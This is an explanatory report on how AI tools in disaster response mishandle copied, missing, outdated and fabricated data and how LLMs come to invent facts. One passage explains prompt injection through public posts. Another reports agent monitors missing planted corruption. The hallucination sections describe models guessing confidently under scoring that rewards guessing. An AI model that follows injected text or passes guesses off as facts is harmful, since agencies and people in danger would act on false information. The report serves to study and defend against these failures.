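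In its preliminary analysis, USGS (2026) found that the processing centre had misread data from five seismometers as one large earthquake. The five readings had only three separate causes. Malfunctioning communications between Reno and the data centres caused false readings from three of the seismometers, the fourth was faulty, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise.

Assuming that faults are independent can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that software checks the stations once a second and that any fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false reading at a given check. If a false alert required five independent faults to coincide, its probability would be 0.001⁵ per check, and one would occur about once in 30 million years. If one communications fault can disturb three stations at once, only three faults have to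 coincide, so the probability rises to 0.001³ and a false alert would occur about once in 30 years.

Real faults are more complicated than this because they last for hours, so other faults can occur at the same time. USGS says that its software has safeguards against such signals but that they "proved insufficient in this case". It does not say whether machine learning contributed to the misreading, but the arithmetic would be the same either way. A flood agency should check whether its gauges and cameras share a power supply, mobile network or software update.

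In March 2026, ShakeAlert's parent system listed several more earthquakes that had not occurred, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, but this time phones did not sound loud alarms (SFist, *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out*, 2026).

### Finding copied reports

Copies are common in text as well. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and many matching articles were outside it.

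Their software cuts each article into overlapping sequences of five words and compares two articles' sets of sequences, A and B, by Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The software divides the number of sequences of text that two articles share by the number that occur in either. If the result is 0.6 or more, it treats the articles as copies. It recognised 92% of reprints from which the researchers had removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. When three LLMs reworded 200 articles and kept the facts, it recognised none of the rewrites. Of the pairs it linked, 18% were false matches, all caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

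Metales and colleagues then tested whether LLMs notice copying without being told about it. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, each backed by one or more reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted. For the last column, the researchers added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

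| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, which an agency could run on its own computers, treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the copied claims with the note, but without it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Newer models may do better, but the test is still relevant to crises because a model reading about an accident on an unfamiliar street has no more background knowledge than these models had about the invented people.

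Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better. To catch reworded copies, Metales and colleagues added a second check, which measures how many of the names in a report are missing from an earlier, similar one. A rewrite usually adds no names, while a reporter who went to the scene usually does. In a test on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, the two checks together cut the share of lies that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites. Rewrites with invented details still got through 34% of the time, because an invented name looks like new information. The name check also recognised only 17% of the same-source articles that journalists had written in the ordinary way. Neither check can catch outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other, which is a problem of fabricated inputs.

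A filter that removes copies can also remove independent reports. If it merges the reports of two neighbours who each saw the flood, the officer sees a 9% probability of flooding, when two independent reports would justify about 34%.

Agencies could instead keep every report and instruct an LLM to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on four recent models with 2,976 artificial cases. In each case, two sources gave three reports apiece on a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt explained how the reports were produced, so the researchers could compute the exact probability and compare it with the model's answer.

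Counting a source's three reports once is correct when they are copies, but it discards good evidence when they share a source label and err independently, as three officers from one police station might. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count such independent reports once every time, and their answers went from almost exact to off by a typical (root mean square) 21 percentage points. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost accuracy on independent reports but gained on copies. A blanket instruction can thus make a good model less accurate, and an agency should compare answers with and without it on past incidents before adopting it. The task is harder in practice than in this experiment because real reports arrive without any explanation of how they depend on each other.

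### Weighting sources that disagree

Once the copies are gone, the remaining sources may still contradict each other. A simple majority vote gives a careless source as much influence as a careful one. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes Bayesian models that weight sources by their accuracy instead. If a source is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9; at 60% it is only 1.5. Suppose that a road crew with a 90% record reports a bridge closed, and three passers-by with 60% records independently report it open. The combined ratio in favour of a closed bridge is

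9 / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 2.7

From even odds, the bridge is closed with a probability of about 73%, although the vote is three to one against.

It is hard to know how reliable each source has been. When the true answers are unknown, software commonly starts from a provisional answer, scores each source against it, adjusts the weights and repeats. If most sources begin by spreading the same rumour, the software will take the rumour as its first answer and give the one accurate witness a bad score. Many accounts that post during a flood have never posted about one before, so they have no record to score. A good record on one question also may not apply to another, since a gauge that has measured a river perfectly for ten years still can't detect a blocked drain.

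Shared mistakes can also reveal copying. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), sources that share many mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because there are many ways to be wrong. Accurate sources can agree without copying because there is only one truth. If two feeds place Mill Street in the same wrong district, one probably copied the other. The method fails when a source copies from a good one, since there are few mistakes to share. It also has trouble when several sources copy the same original, or when a source copies from another copier.

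When nobody knows how far two sources depend on each other, engineers can choose a deliberately cautious rule. One such rule, covariance intersection, combines two estimates with error variances V₁ and V₂ into one with variance V:

1 / V = w / V₁ + (1 − w) / V₂

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the two weights add up to 1, the rule never counts the same information twice. For the two flood forecasts with a typical error of 40 cm each, it always gives a combined error of 40 cm, so an agency whose forecasts err independently gives up the gain from averaging them. That is sensible when a wrong figure could cause a town to be evacuated, but wasteful if the agency could find out where its forecasts come from.

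Some conflicts disappear when the software considers more than one explanation. On Mill Street, the post reported water in the kitchen while the gauge showed the river within its banks. Suppose the officer starts with 2% for a river flood, 2% for a blocked drain and 96% for no flood. The post is five times likelier if there is water, whatever its cause. The normal gauge reading is ten times less likely if the river has flooded, but a blocked drain does not affect it. Multiplying gives these relative weights:

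river flood: 2 × 5 × 0.1 = 1

blocked drain: 2 × 5 × 1 = 10

no flood: 96 × 1 × 1 = 96

Dividing each by their total, 107, gives about 1%, 9% and 90%. Software with only the categories "flood" and "no flood" would count the gauge reading against both kinds of flood and put the chance of any flood at 2% instead of 10%. It would discount the woman's post because of a gauge that could not have detected flooding from her drain.

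LLM systems handle conflicting evidence less formally. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a method that searches each source for evidence on a claim and on its opposite, removes the overlap, and pools the rest across sources. An LLM then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Searching for the opposite helps guard against one-sided results, and the third label lets the system leave a disagreement unresolved. But the method removes overlap within each source before pooling, so a reworded copy in a second source would still look like additional support.

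A later report that contradicts an earlier one can also be wrong. Shao and colleagues cite an image-recognition study by Zhou and Lu in which a second source sometimes disagreed with the first answer. Always accepting the second source would have replaced a correct answer in 18% to 46% of these conflicts. A dispatcher's system should therefore keep both versions visible until someone has checked them.

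### Moving the alert threshold

The table shows how the results of the earlier example, with 10 real emergencies among 10,000 items, change when an agency raises or lowers the score that triggers an alert. The middle row shows the software as described earlier, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same software at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Emergencies found | Harmless items flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Misses | Precision |
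|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 499.5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 0.5 | 9% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 7.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 41% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 2.5 more emergencies but adds 90 false alerts. Lowering it one more step catches another 0.4 emergencies and adds another 400 false alerts. The best row depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alert. As an agency lowers the threshold further, each extra emergency caught usually brings more false alerts, because the agency has already caught the obvious cases.

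Omnilert has chosen a low threshold. The company told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. The choice is defensible if the people who receive the alerts treat them as unconfirmed. But the officers sent to Kenwood drew their guns, and the students allege that the officers had the picture but failed to review it first. A low threshold also doesn't help if a gun never appears on camera. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025.

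ShakeAlert's designers face the same choice with real earthquakes. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, California, set off alerts as far away as Oakland, where people felt very little. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that alerts are delivered for shaking rated "weak" or stronger on the standard intensity scale. Palma's *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (2026) reports that phones in northern Nevada, more than 180 miles from the epicentre, also received the alert. The system had overestimated the earthquake's size, and a seismologist told Palma that extra alerts were preferable to missed ones. Neither outlet reports how many dangerous earthquakes a higher minimum would miss, which readers would need to know to judge the current one.

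Changing a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, an agency needs new information. Suppose a second check passes 95% of the real emergencies and 5% of the false alerts, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Applying it to the middle row leaves about 9 true alerts and 5 false ones. Precision rises from 9% to 64%, but the check misses half an emergency on average.

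It is hard to keep two checks' mistakes unrelated when the second check is a person looking at the same picture. A dark shape at an awkward angle can mislead both the software and the reviewer, as it apparently did at Omnilert. In *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, Jacobs reports that a middle school locked down even though the supplier, ZeroEyes, has analysts confirm each detection before it notifies anyone. A second camera angle or a call to someone at the scene would be a better test, because either could be right when the first picture is misleading.

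A school safety office can spare two minutes for such checks, but an earthquake warning has to arrive before the shaking, and each additional station ShakeAlert waits for shortens the warning time. USGS says it wants to prevent more false alerts while keeping detection extremely fast, so it cannot simply wait for more stations to agree. It can, however, stop counting stations that share a communications link as independent sources, which adds no delay.

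## What happens when the incoming data are missing, outdated or false?

AI systems usually produce an answer even when the data they need are missing, outdated or false, and the answer seldom looks less certain than usual. A district that has lost its phone network can appear unharmed on a map, and a fake photograph can appear as a real incident. Comparing dates is an easy way to guard against some of these failures. Missing reports are harder to guard against because the places that most need help are often the first to lose contact.

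### Places that send nothing

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. According to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC Situation Report #02* (2025), St. Elizabeth, one of the hardest-hit parishes, at first lost 90% of its internet connectivity, while St. Andrew, next to the capital, lost 50%. By 3 November the losses had fallen to 70% in St. Elizabeth and 18% in St. Andrew.

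Suppose, to keep things simple, that 1,000 households in each parish needed rescue, that these figures describe how many of them could get online, and that one in ten of those posted a request. The number of posts at first would be

St. Elizabeth: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 10

St. Andrew: 1,000 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 50

A map of posts would make St. Andrew look five times worse off than St. Elizabeth, although the need is equal. If connectivity were at its 3 November level, people in St. Elizabeth would send 30 posts, and an analyst might conclude that the emergency there was growing when engineers had only repaired part of the network. Dividing each count by the share of people online removes the distortion, but a figure based on ten posts is rough, and no correction works for a place that is completely cut off.

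Bayes' rule shows how much silence is worth as evidence. Suppose that an officer gives a village a 50% chance of being flooded. If its phones work, a flooded village might have a 5% chance of sending no report and a dry one a 90% chance, so silence lowers the probability of a flood to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

If the network is down, the village sends nothing either way, and the probability stays at 50%. It should arguably rise, since whatever brought down the phone mast may have brought down houses too. Software can make this distinction only if it receives data on the state of the network. During Melissa, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, mapped connectivity for responders in near real time.

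The people running the response knew how much they were missing. In IBTimes UK's *The Agonising Wait*, a fire superintendent said that the authorities had not reached about 15 of St. Elizabeth's roughly three dozen communities. A system that only counts reports cannot show how many communities have not been reached.

In *CrisiSense-RAG*, Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi (2026) tested four LLMs on data from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. The models estimated what percentage of each ZIP code area had flooded, using tweets, calls to the city's 311 line (for non-emergency problems), rainfall readings, past losses and aerial photographs. Across 110 areas, the average error ranged from 8.9 percentage points for the best model to 19.6 for the worst. The models gave estimates near zero for areas without local tweets or calls, even those that had flooded, and the underestimates clustered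 on the outskirts, where people had posted little.

Deliberately removing the tweets raised the error in flood extent by 4.4 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. Estimates of building damage changed much less, because the models could still use the 311 calls and the records of past losses. An agency can run the same test on its own system by deleting one source at a time from the data for a past disaster, to find out in advance which outage would reduce accuracy most.

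Some sources do not depend on anyone at the scene having a phone. Direct Relief's *Using Technology to Measure Power Outages, Critical Infrastructure Damage After Hurricane Melissa* (2025) describes an estimate that 600,000 to 700,000 Jamaicans had no electricity, and a Microsoft tool that marked buildings, including health facilities, as probably damaged. Neither can locate a person trapped in a building, but both can help responders direct helicopters to parishes that have stopped sending reports.

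### A map of reports is not a map of need

Reports can be just as uneven when every phone works. In *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness*, Esparza, Farahmand and colleagues (2022) compared flood reports from 311 calls and Waze, a navigation app on which drivers mark flooded roads, with damage claims to FEMA, the American disaster agency. They studied the floods from Tropical Storm Imelda in Houston in 2019 and Hurricane Ida in New York in 2021. They found areas with heavy damage and few reports, or the reverse, where minority populations live.

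Part of the gap came from the choice of call category. Including calls about drainage and debris in Houston, and about sewers in New York, captured more of the affected communities. Someone who reports a blocked sewer may well have a flooded basement. Using larger areas also reduced the gap, but a boat crew needs to know which street to go to.

The study has two weaknesses. FEMA released its claims only by census tract, so for smaller areas the comparison relies partly on figures that Esparza and colleagues estimated from each area's size. Claims are also self-reported, so a family that does not know how to file one is missing from both datasets, and the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

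Social media data also underrepresent some groups and places. *Beyond What Is Visible* (2026) cites research showing that White users are overrepresented in disaster-related discussions on Twitter and that Hispanic and Black people are underrepresented, by amounts that vary between regions. Esparza and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Hurricane Sandy that found little Twitter activity on Staten Island, where the storm had killed many people. An agency that sent help in proportion to tweets would have sent the island very little.

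Filtering can make missing data worse. Xiao and colleagues reduced about 24 million Harvey tweets to 458,453 by removing reposts and spam, keeping tweets with words such as "flood" or "rescue", and dropping those with words such as "music". English keywords exclude most posts in other languages, and excluding "music" could remove posts from people stranded in a music school. Spoken requests can also get worse answers than written ones. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (2026), two models gave a detailed, usable answer to a written emergency question but a generic one when the same question was spoken, so people who cannot read or type would get the worse answer.

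A map can at least use different colours for "no damage" and "no data", but software can easily record both as the same value. In two of the Harvey areas, the image analysis failed and returned a flood extent of 0%, which is also what it would return for dry land.

### Old records and wrong places

A stale record was correct when it was made, so only its date looks wrong. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked five LLM agents for a country's most recent population figure, but secretly replaced the current figure of 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, leaving the year in the data. Three agents presented the old figure as current, while two noticed the date and supplied the 2024 figure. A relief agency that used the old figure to plan water or vaccine supplies would plan for 220 million too few people. A list of open shelters can go out of date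 within an hour, and a test alert left in a feed can look like a live one.

Photographs can also be outdated. Hurricane Harvey's flooding peaked around 27 and 28 August, but the aerial photographs that Xiao and colleagues used date from 31 August, after most of the water had drained away. Their system therefore uses the text whenever a photograph shows dry ground and the text reports flooding. This is sensible when the photograph was taken after a real flood had drained, but it also means that a dry photograph could never correct a false report. A better rule would compare the time of the photograph with the time of the report, and count a dry photograph taken during the supposed flood as evidence against the report.

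Locations are often missing. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of tweets include coordinates, so their system searched for street and neighbourhood names instead. Only 60% of the tweets it retrieved mentioned a street or neighbourhood, and some were about a neighbouring area.

Even a tweet with an accurate location can mislead if it describes only part of the area being assessed. In one Houston ZIP code, most of the useful tweets named flooded highways, and nobody had tweeted about the residential streets behind them. As a result, the model estimated that water covered 35% of the area, when it actually covered 72%. In another ZIP code, one tweet compared a road to a river and others described a bayou far over its banks. The model estimated 70%, but the true figure was 38%.

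### Faulty sensors and faulty labels

Sensors fail by sticking at one value, drifting slowly from the true value, or picking up something they were not meant to measure. Simple rules catch many of these faults. For example, a rule can flag a river gauge that shows exactly the same level through six hours of heavy rain, because the gauge is probably broken.

Requiring several sensors to agree is a stronger safeguard, but ShakeAlert's rule did not prevent the false earthquake alert in Nevada. According to Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), the system needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, before it issues an alert, and the shared communications fault had already supplied data from three of the four. Round-the-clock staff caught the error only after phones had sounded.

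Faults in training data affect a system earlier than faults in incoming data, and they are harder to see. A classifier learns from all its labels, including the wrong ones. Some labels are wrong because the question is hard, such as what counts as an impact in a tweet. Others are wrong because nobody reported what happened. For example, a model trained on Google's dataset of reported flash floods may learn that a place was dry when it had flooded but nobody there reported it.

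Wrong labels also distort test scores, which can lead an agency to choose the worse system. Suppose that 100 neighbourhoods flooded and people reported 60 of them. Software that correctly found all 100 would have a precision of only 60% when checked against the reports, while software that had learned to ignore neighbourhoods without reports would have a precision of 100%.

### Events unlike the training data

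Distribution shift takes several forms, which need different remedies. Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y its correct label. The inputs can change, so that P(x) differs from the training data, as when software trained on daylight images is used on photographs of a disaster at night. The base rate P(y) can also change, in which case an agency can recalculate precision as in the previous section. A change in P(y | x), the meaning of a given input, is the most troublesome. In an ordinary week, a sudden drop in calls from a town means that the town is calm. After a phone tower collapses, the same drop may mean that people who need help cannot call, and a model cannot learn this from ordinary weeks, however much data it has.

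In an unprecedented event, data can be missing, outdated and false all at once. The system in the Harvey study received records of losses from 2010 to 2016, which were of little use for predicting the effects of a storm that stalled over the city for four days. The 2021 floods in Germany's Ahr Valley cut power and communications, which hindered both warnings and rescue. People also extrapolate from experience. *The User Perspective on Island-Ready 6G Communication* (2025) cites a survey of residents of the two affected states, in which 85% of those who received a warning had not expected severe flooding.

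Experiments that deliberately degrade the input can show how a model behaves when conditions change. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small image-reading models 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and then blurred, compressed, tilted, overexposed or darkened the photographs. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes a similar test with text, in which two of Anthropic's Claude models solved mathematical problems using software that sometimes returned a plausible but false result.

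| Model | What the researchers changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | Severe darkness | 99% | 22% |
| SmolVLM | Severe darkness | 97% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku | False result from a tool | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet | False result from a tool | 100% | 81% |

In severe darkness, Qwen2-VL did no better than chance, which is 25% with four labels. Its average stated confidence fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, so an operator watching that number would have had no reason to suspect a problem. With blur, compression, glare, tilt or low resolution, its accuracy stayed at 87% or above.

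Ferdous tested two small models on food photographs darkened by computer, which are very different from images of collapsed buildings. The test is still relevant because an agency might run such models on a laptop or drone without a network connection, and rescuers work at night. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) reports the same pattern in three larger commercial models, all now old. Their accuracy fell as the images got worse, but their stated confidence did not fall accordingly. Models that more often declined to answer did better. The tool experiment is also small, with fewer than 30 corrupted problems per model. It shows that false results do harm, but it is too small to establish which Claude model resists them better.

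### Rumours, fake images and hostile text

Incoming data may also be deliberately false. In *The New Disaster Frontier*, Erokhin and Landicho (2025) describe the period just after a disaster as an information vacuum, which rumours fill before officials have anything to announce. They cite an analysis of earthquake posts in which bot-like accounts were disproportionately active in spreading conspiracy stories. A system that measures importance by volume would rank those stories highly.

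Rumours are more convincing when they build on something true. Moise (2026), in *Valul de conținut fals creat cu IA ia amploare*, summarises a BBC report on flooding in Hengzhou, China, in July 2026. Hundreds of snakes had escaped from a breeding farm, and fake images then appeared to show crocodiles loose in a river as well. Elsewhere, false videos about coming power cuts led people to rush out for water and food. Software that scores posts for plausibility would struggle to reject the crocodile images, because the real snake escape made them more believable.

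Presenting an old photograph of a real flood as current is simpler than generating a fake image. A test for AI generation will not detect the deception because the picture is genuine. An earlier copy online can reveal it, as can a detail that does not fit the claimed location, such as a shop sign in the wrong language.

After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, England, on the evening of 3 December 2025, a fake image spread on social media that appeared to show part of Lancaster's Carlisle Bridge in ruins. Luck reports in *Fake AI-generated image of damaged bridge causes rail disruption* that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, learned of the image at around 12.30 a.m. It stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The bridge was intact. 1News (2025) reports that 32 passenger and freight services were delayed.

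The basic facts are well established, but the image's origin is less certain. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS still described it as suspected to be AI-generated in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), and said that its source was unverified and no formal investigation was open. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, called it AI-generated without qualification in answer to a parliamentary question, published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025).

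Network Rail was right to stop the trains. If a train on a broken bridge would be 10,000 times as bad as a 90-minute delay, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of damage exceeds one in 10,000, and an unexplained photograph taken after an earthquake puts the chance well above that. But such a low threshold also makes the railway vulnerable, because anyone with an image generator can cause the same delay again. Hendy explained that Network Rail treats such images like a phone call from a stranger. It cautions or stops trains and sends staff, while others check driver reports, CCTV and structural monitoring. Doing these things in parallel keeps the delay short without assuming that the picture is fake.

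In a worse case, in April 2026, a wolf named Neukgu dug its way out of a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea, and a man used AI to make a picture of it at a nearby road junction. According to Asia Business Daily's *I Did It for Fun*, the city sent residents an alert that the wolf had gone towards the junction, officials used the picture in briefings, and search teams left the hills near the zoo for another district. The wolf remained free for nine days. Police later found the suspect partly by comparing the picture with CCTV from around the zoo. If someone had checked that footage before the city sent its alert, the searchers might have stayed in the hills.

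In July 2026, on the fifth day of the search for a missing 11-year-old boy, police in Calgary, Canada, warned that AI-made images and videos about him were diverting resources from the search. One false report claimed that he was dead, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Police warn AI images clouding search for missing 11-year-old boy in Calgary* (2026). The police kept searching as though he was alive. Acting on that report would have done far more harm than following a false sighting.

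Attackers can also target the software directly through text, which is known as prompt injection. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one sequence of text, so a post or web page can contain sentences that the model follows as if they came from its operator. Filters catch some attempts, but no existing filter catches them all. Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. If the model that reads public posts cannot send an alert or close an incident, a hostile post can at worst corrupt a summary.

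### Checking data on entry

Metadata, such as the time and place stored in a photo file, take almost no effort to check and expose careless mistakes. But a determined faker can edit them, and many genuine images lose their metadata when shared. Editing can also remove labels that mark a picture as AI-generated, according to the experts Moise cites, so a missing label does not prove that a picture is real. Image quality is just as easy to check, and Ferdous recommends doing so before the model processes a dark picture, because the model's confidence will not reveal the problem.

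Image forensics looks for traces that generators leave behind. *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) explains that most detectors grew out of efforts to catch fake faces. They look for odd skin or blinking, which don't appear in a picture of a broken bridge. When investigators examined several suspected fakes in 2025, including footage of protests in Georgia, the detection teams warned that their tools relied on human features. Real footage with artificial smoke or damage added is even harder to detect.

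Even a decent detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incoming disaster photographs are fake, and that a detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It would flag 16 fake photographs and 49 real ones. An agency that deleted everything flagged would lose about three real photographs for each fake it removed, so a person should review flagged photographs before any are deleted.

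Automatic monitors for LLM agents also often miss corrupted data. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), researchers planted corrupted content in 313 runs. Monitors that watched the agent's behaviour caught only 27% of these, because an agent reading false data behaves much like one reading true data. Adding checks on the content, such as whether a retrieved document was relevant, raised the figure to 58%.

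Comparing a report with a sensor reading is a stronger check, provided the sensor could have detected the event. But the comparison should not be left to an LLM. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) describes tests in which users contradicted sensors that were always right, and numerical readings had almost no influence on the models' decisions. The researchers attribute this to the format, since a model that distrusted sensors would have distrusted them in any format. Ordinary code can instead compare a gauge reading with a flood threshold and pass the result to the model in words.

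Waiting for more reports is another check, but it is slow. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) describes a tweet-based map of earthquake damage in California that took about 12 to 14 hours to stabilize. That is soon enough for planning repairs but could be too late to rescue people trapped under rubble.

The most convincing check is to have a person look at the scene. In Lancaster, this settled the matter in about 90 minutes at night, on a working railway with staff nearby. A phone call to somebody who lives beside the bridge would take two minutes and might be enough to decide how urgently to send a crew. Neither check is always possible. The day after Melissa, a Jamaica Red Cross spokesperson told ABC News (Good Morning America, 2025) that contact with some hard-hit communities was lost, and roads in much of St. Elizabeth were also blocked.

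## When do language models invent or omit facts in crisis reports?

LLMs are most likely to invent a fact when a report calls for a detail that neither their training data nor the supplied documents contain. They could write "unknown" instead, but most of the tests developers use reward guessing. Omissions are harder to notice because they leave no false sentence behind. A model can also omit a warning that it never received. In a test with real American weather alerts, an LLM without access to the alerts told users in 38% of cases that conditions were calm or that they faced no immediate threat.

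### Invention, distortion and omission

Suppose an LLM summarises the post from Mill Street. It invents a fact if it adds that water has reached the primary school, which no source mentions. It distorts the source if it writes that the bridge has collapsed, when the woman wrote only that it was shut. It omits a fact if it leaves out her mother. Inventions can be large. For example, an AI tool's output to a British police force included a football match that never took place.

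A dispatcher can find hallucinations, which include invented and distorted facts, by checking each sentence of the summary against the sources. That check doesn't reveal omissions. To find those, someone has to go through the sources and look for each important fact in the summary, which takes much longer.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on hallucination and distinguishes faithfulness (agreement with a supplied source) from factuality (agreement with the world). A summary of a false post about a collapsed bridge can be faithful to the post and still be wrong. A model can also use its training data to correct a source's mistake without flagging the change, which makes the summary true but leaves an analyst unable to trace where the statement came from.

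Researchers define "intrinsic" hallucinations differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt, while Müller and colleagues use it for internal inconsistency. An agency comparing two suppliers' hallucination rates should first check what each supplier counted as a hallucination.

### Why training produces false statements

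In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. It learns spelling and grammar easily because they follow patterns, but no pattern reveals a person's birthday, so a model that has not seen the date can only produce a plausible one. Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

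Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can do the judging, because it assigns a probability to every text, and one can treat texts above a certain probability as valid. The two error rates are related by

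error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V| / |E| is about 0.5%. If the model judges dates no better than a coin toss, its judging error is 50%, and if δ is also negligible, it will get at least 99% of such birthdays wrong.

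For facts that follow no pattern, the share that appears exactly once in the training data gives a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that many facts seen only once suggest that many others are missing from the data. Training text repeats capital cities often, so models rarely get them wrong.

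Many facts in a situation report are more like people's birthdays than capital cities, because they appear rarely or never in training data. The capacity of a village school hall may appear on the web once or not at all, and this morning's casualty figures are not in any training data. The model therefore has to get these facts from the documents it is given. But the proof applies only to models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Companies train them further and often connect them to a search engine, so the formula helps to explain where errors come from but cannot be used to predict the error rate of a finished product.

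Models can also repeat false statements from their training text, or be badly suited to a task. For example, most LLMs process text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard for them to count letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 found two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A related model spelled out the word first and correctly found one.

### Why tests encourage guessing

Later training should teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points more on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined for the 2025 paper, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance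 and one gave partial credit.

Scoring models on accuracy alone can make the less reliable one look better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini by answering almost everything, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the deduction. Suppose that a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points and that the model's answer has a probability p of being right. The expected score is

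p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for a wrong answer. That threshold is 50% for a one-point deduction, 75% for three points, and 90% for nine.

They told four models such rules, all recent at the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the deduction grew, but not nearly enough. With deductions of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

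The researchers also had a model answer each question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Their results imply that, under the usual scoring, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions and its correct answers from 71% to 61%. Most crisis agencies would welcome that trade, but it lowers the model's score by ten points on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

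Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper. They changed only the instructions to already trained models and did not train any under the new scoring, so the study cannot show how far hallucination would fall if the popular tests changed. Test scores are probably not the only incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models learn to produce what the raters prefer.

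Müller and colleagues cite a proof that no LLM can avoid hallucination on every possible input, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can decline to answer. The two positions are largely compatible, because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which OpenAI does not count.

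Declining has a cost of its own in a crisis. Suppose that a correct statement in a report gains one point, a wrong one costs L points, and silence costs M points because nobody follows up. Including the statement is worthwhile when

p > (L − M) / (1 + L)

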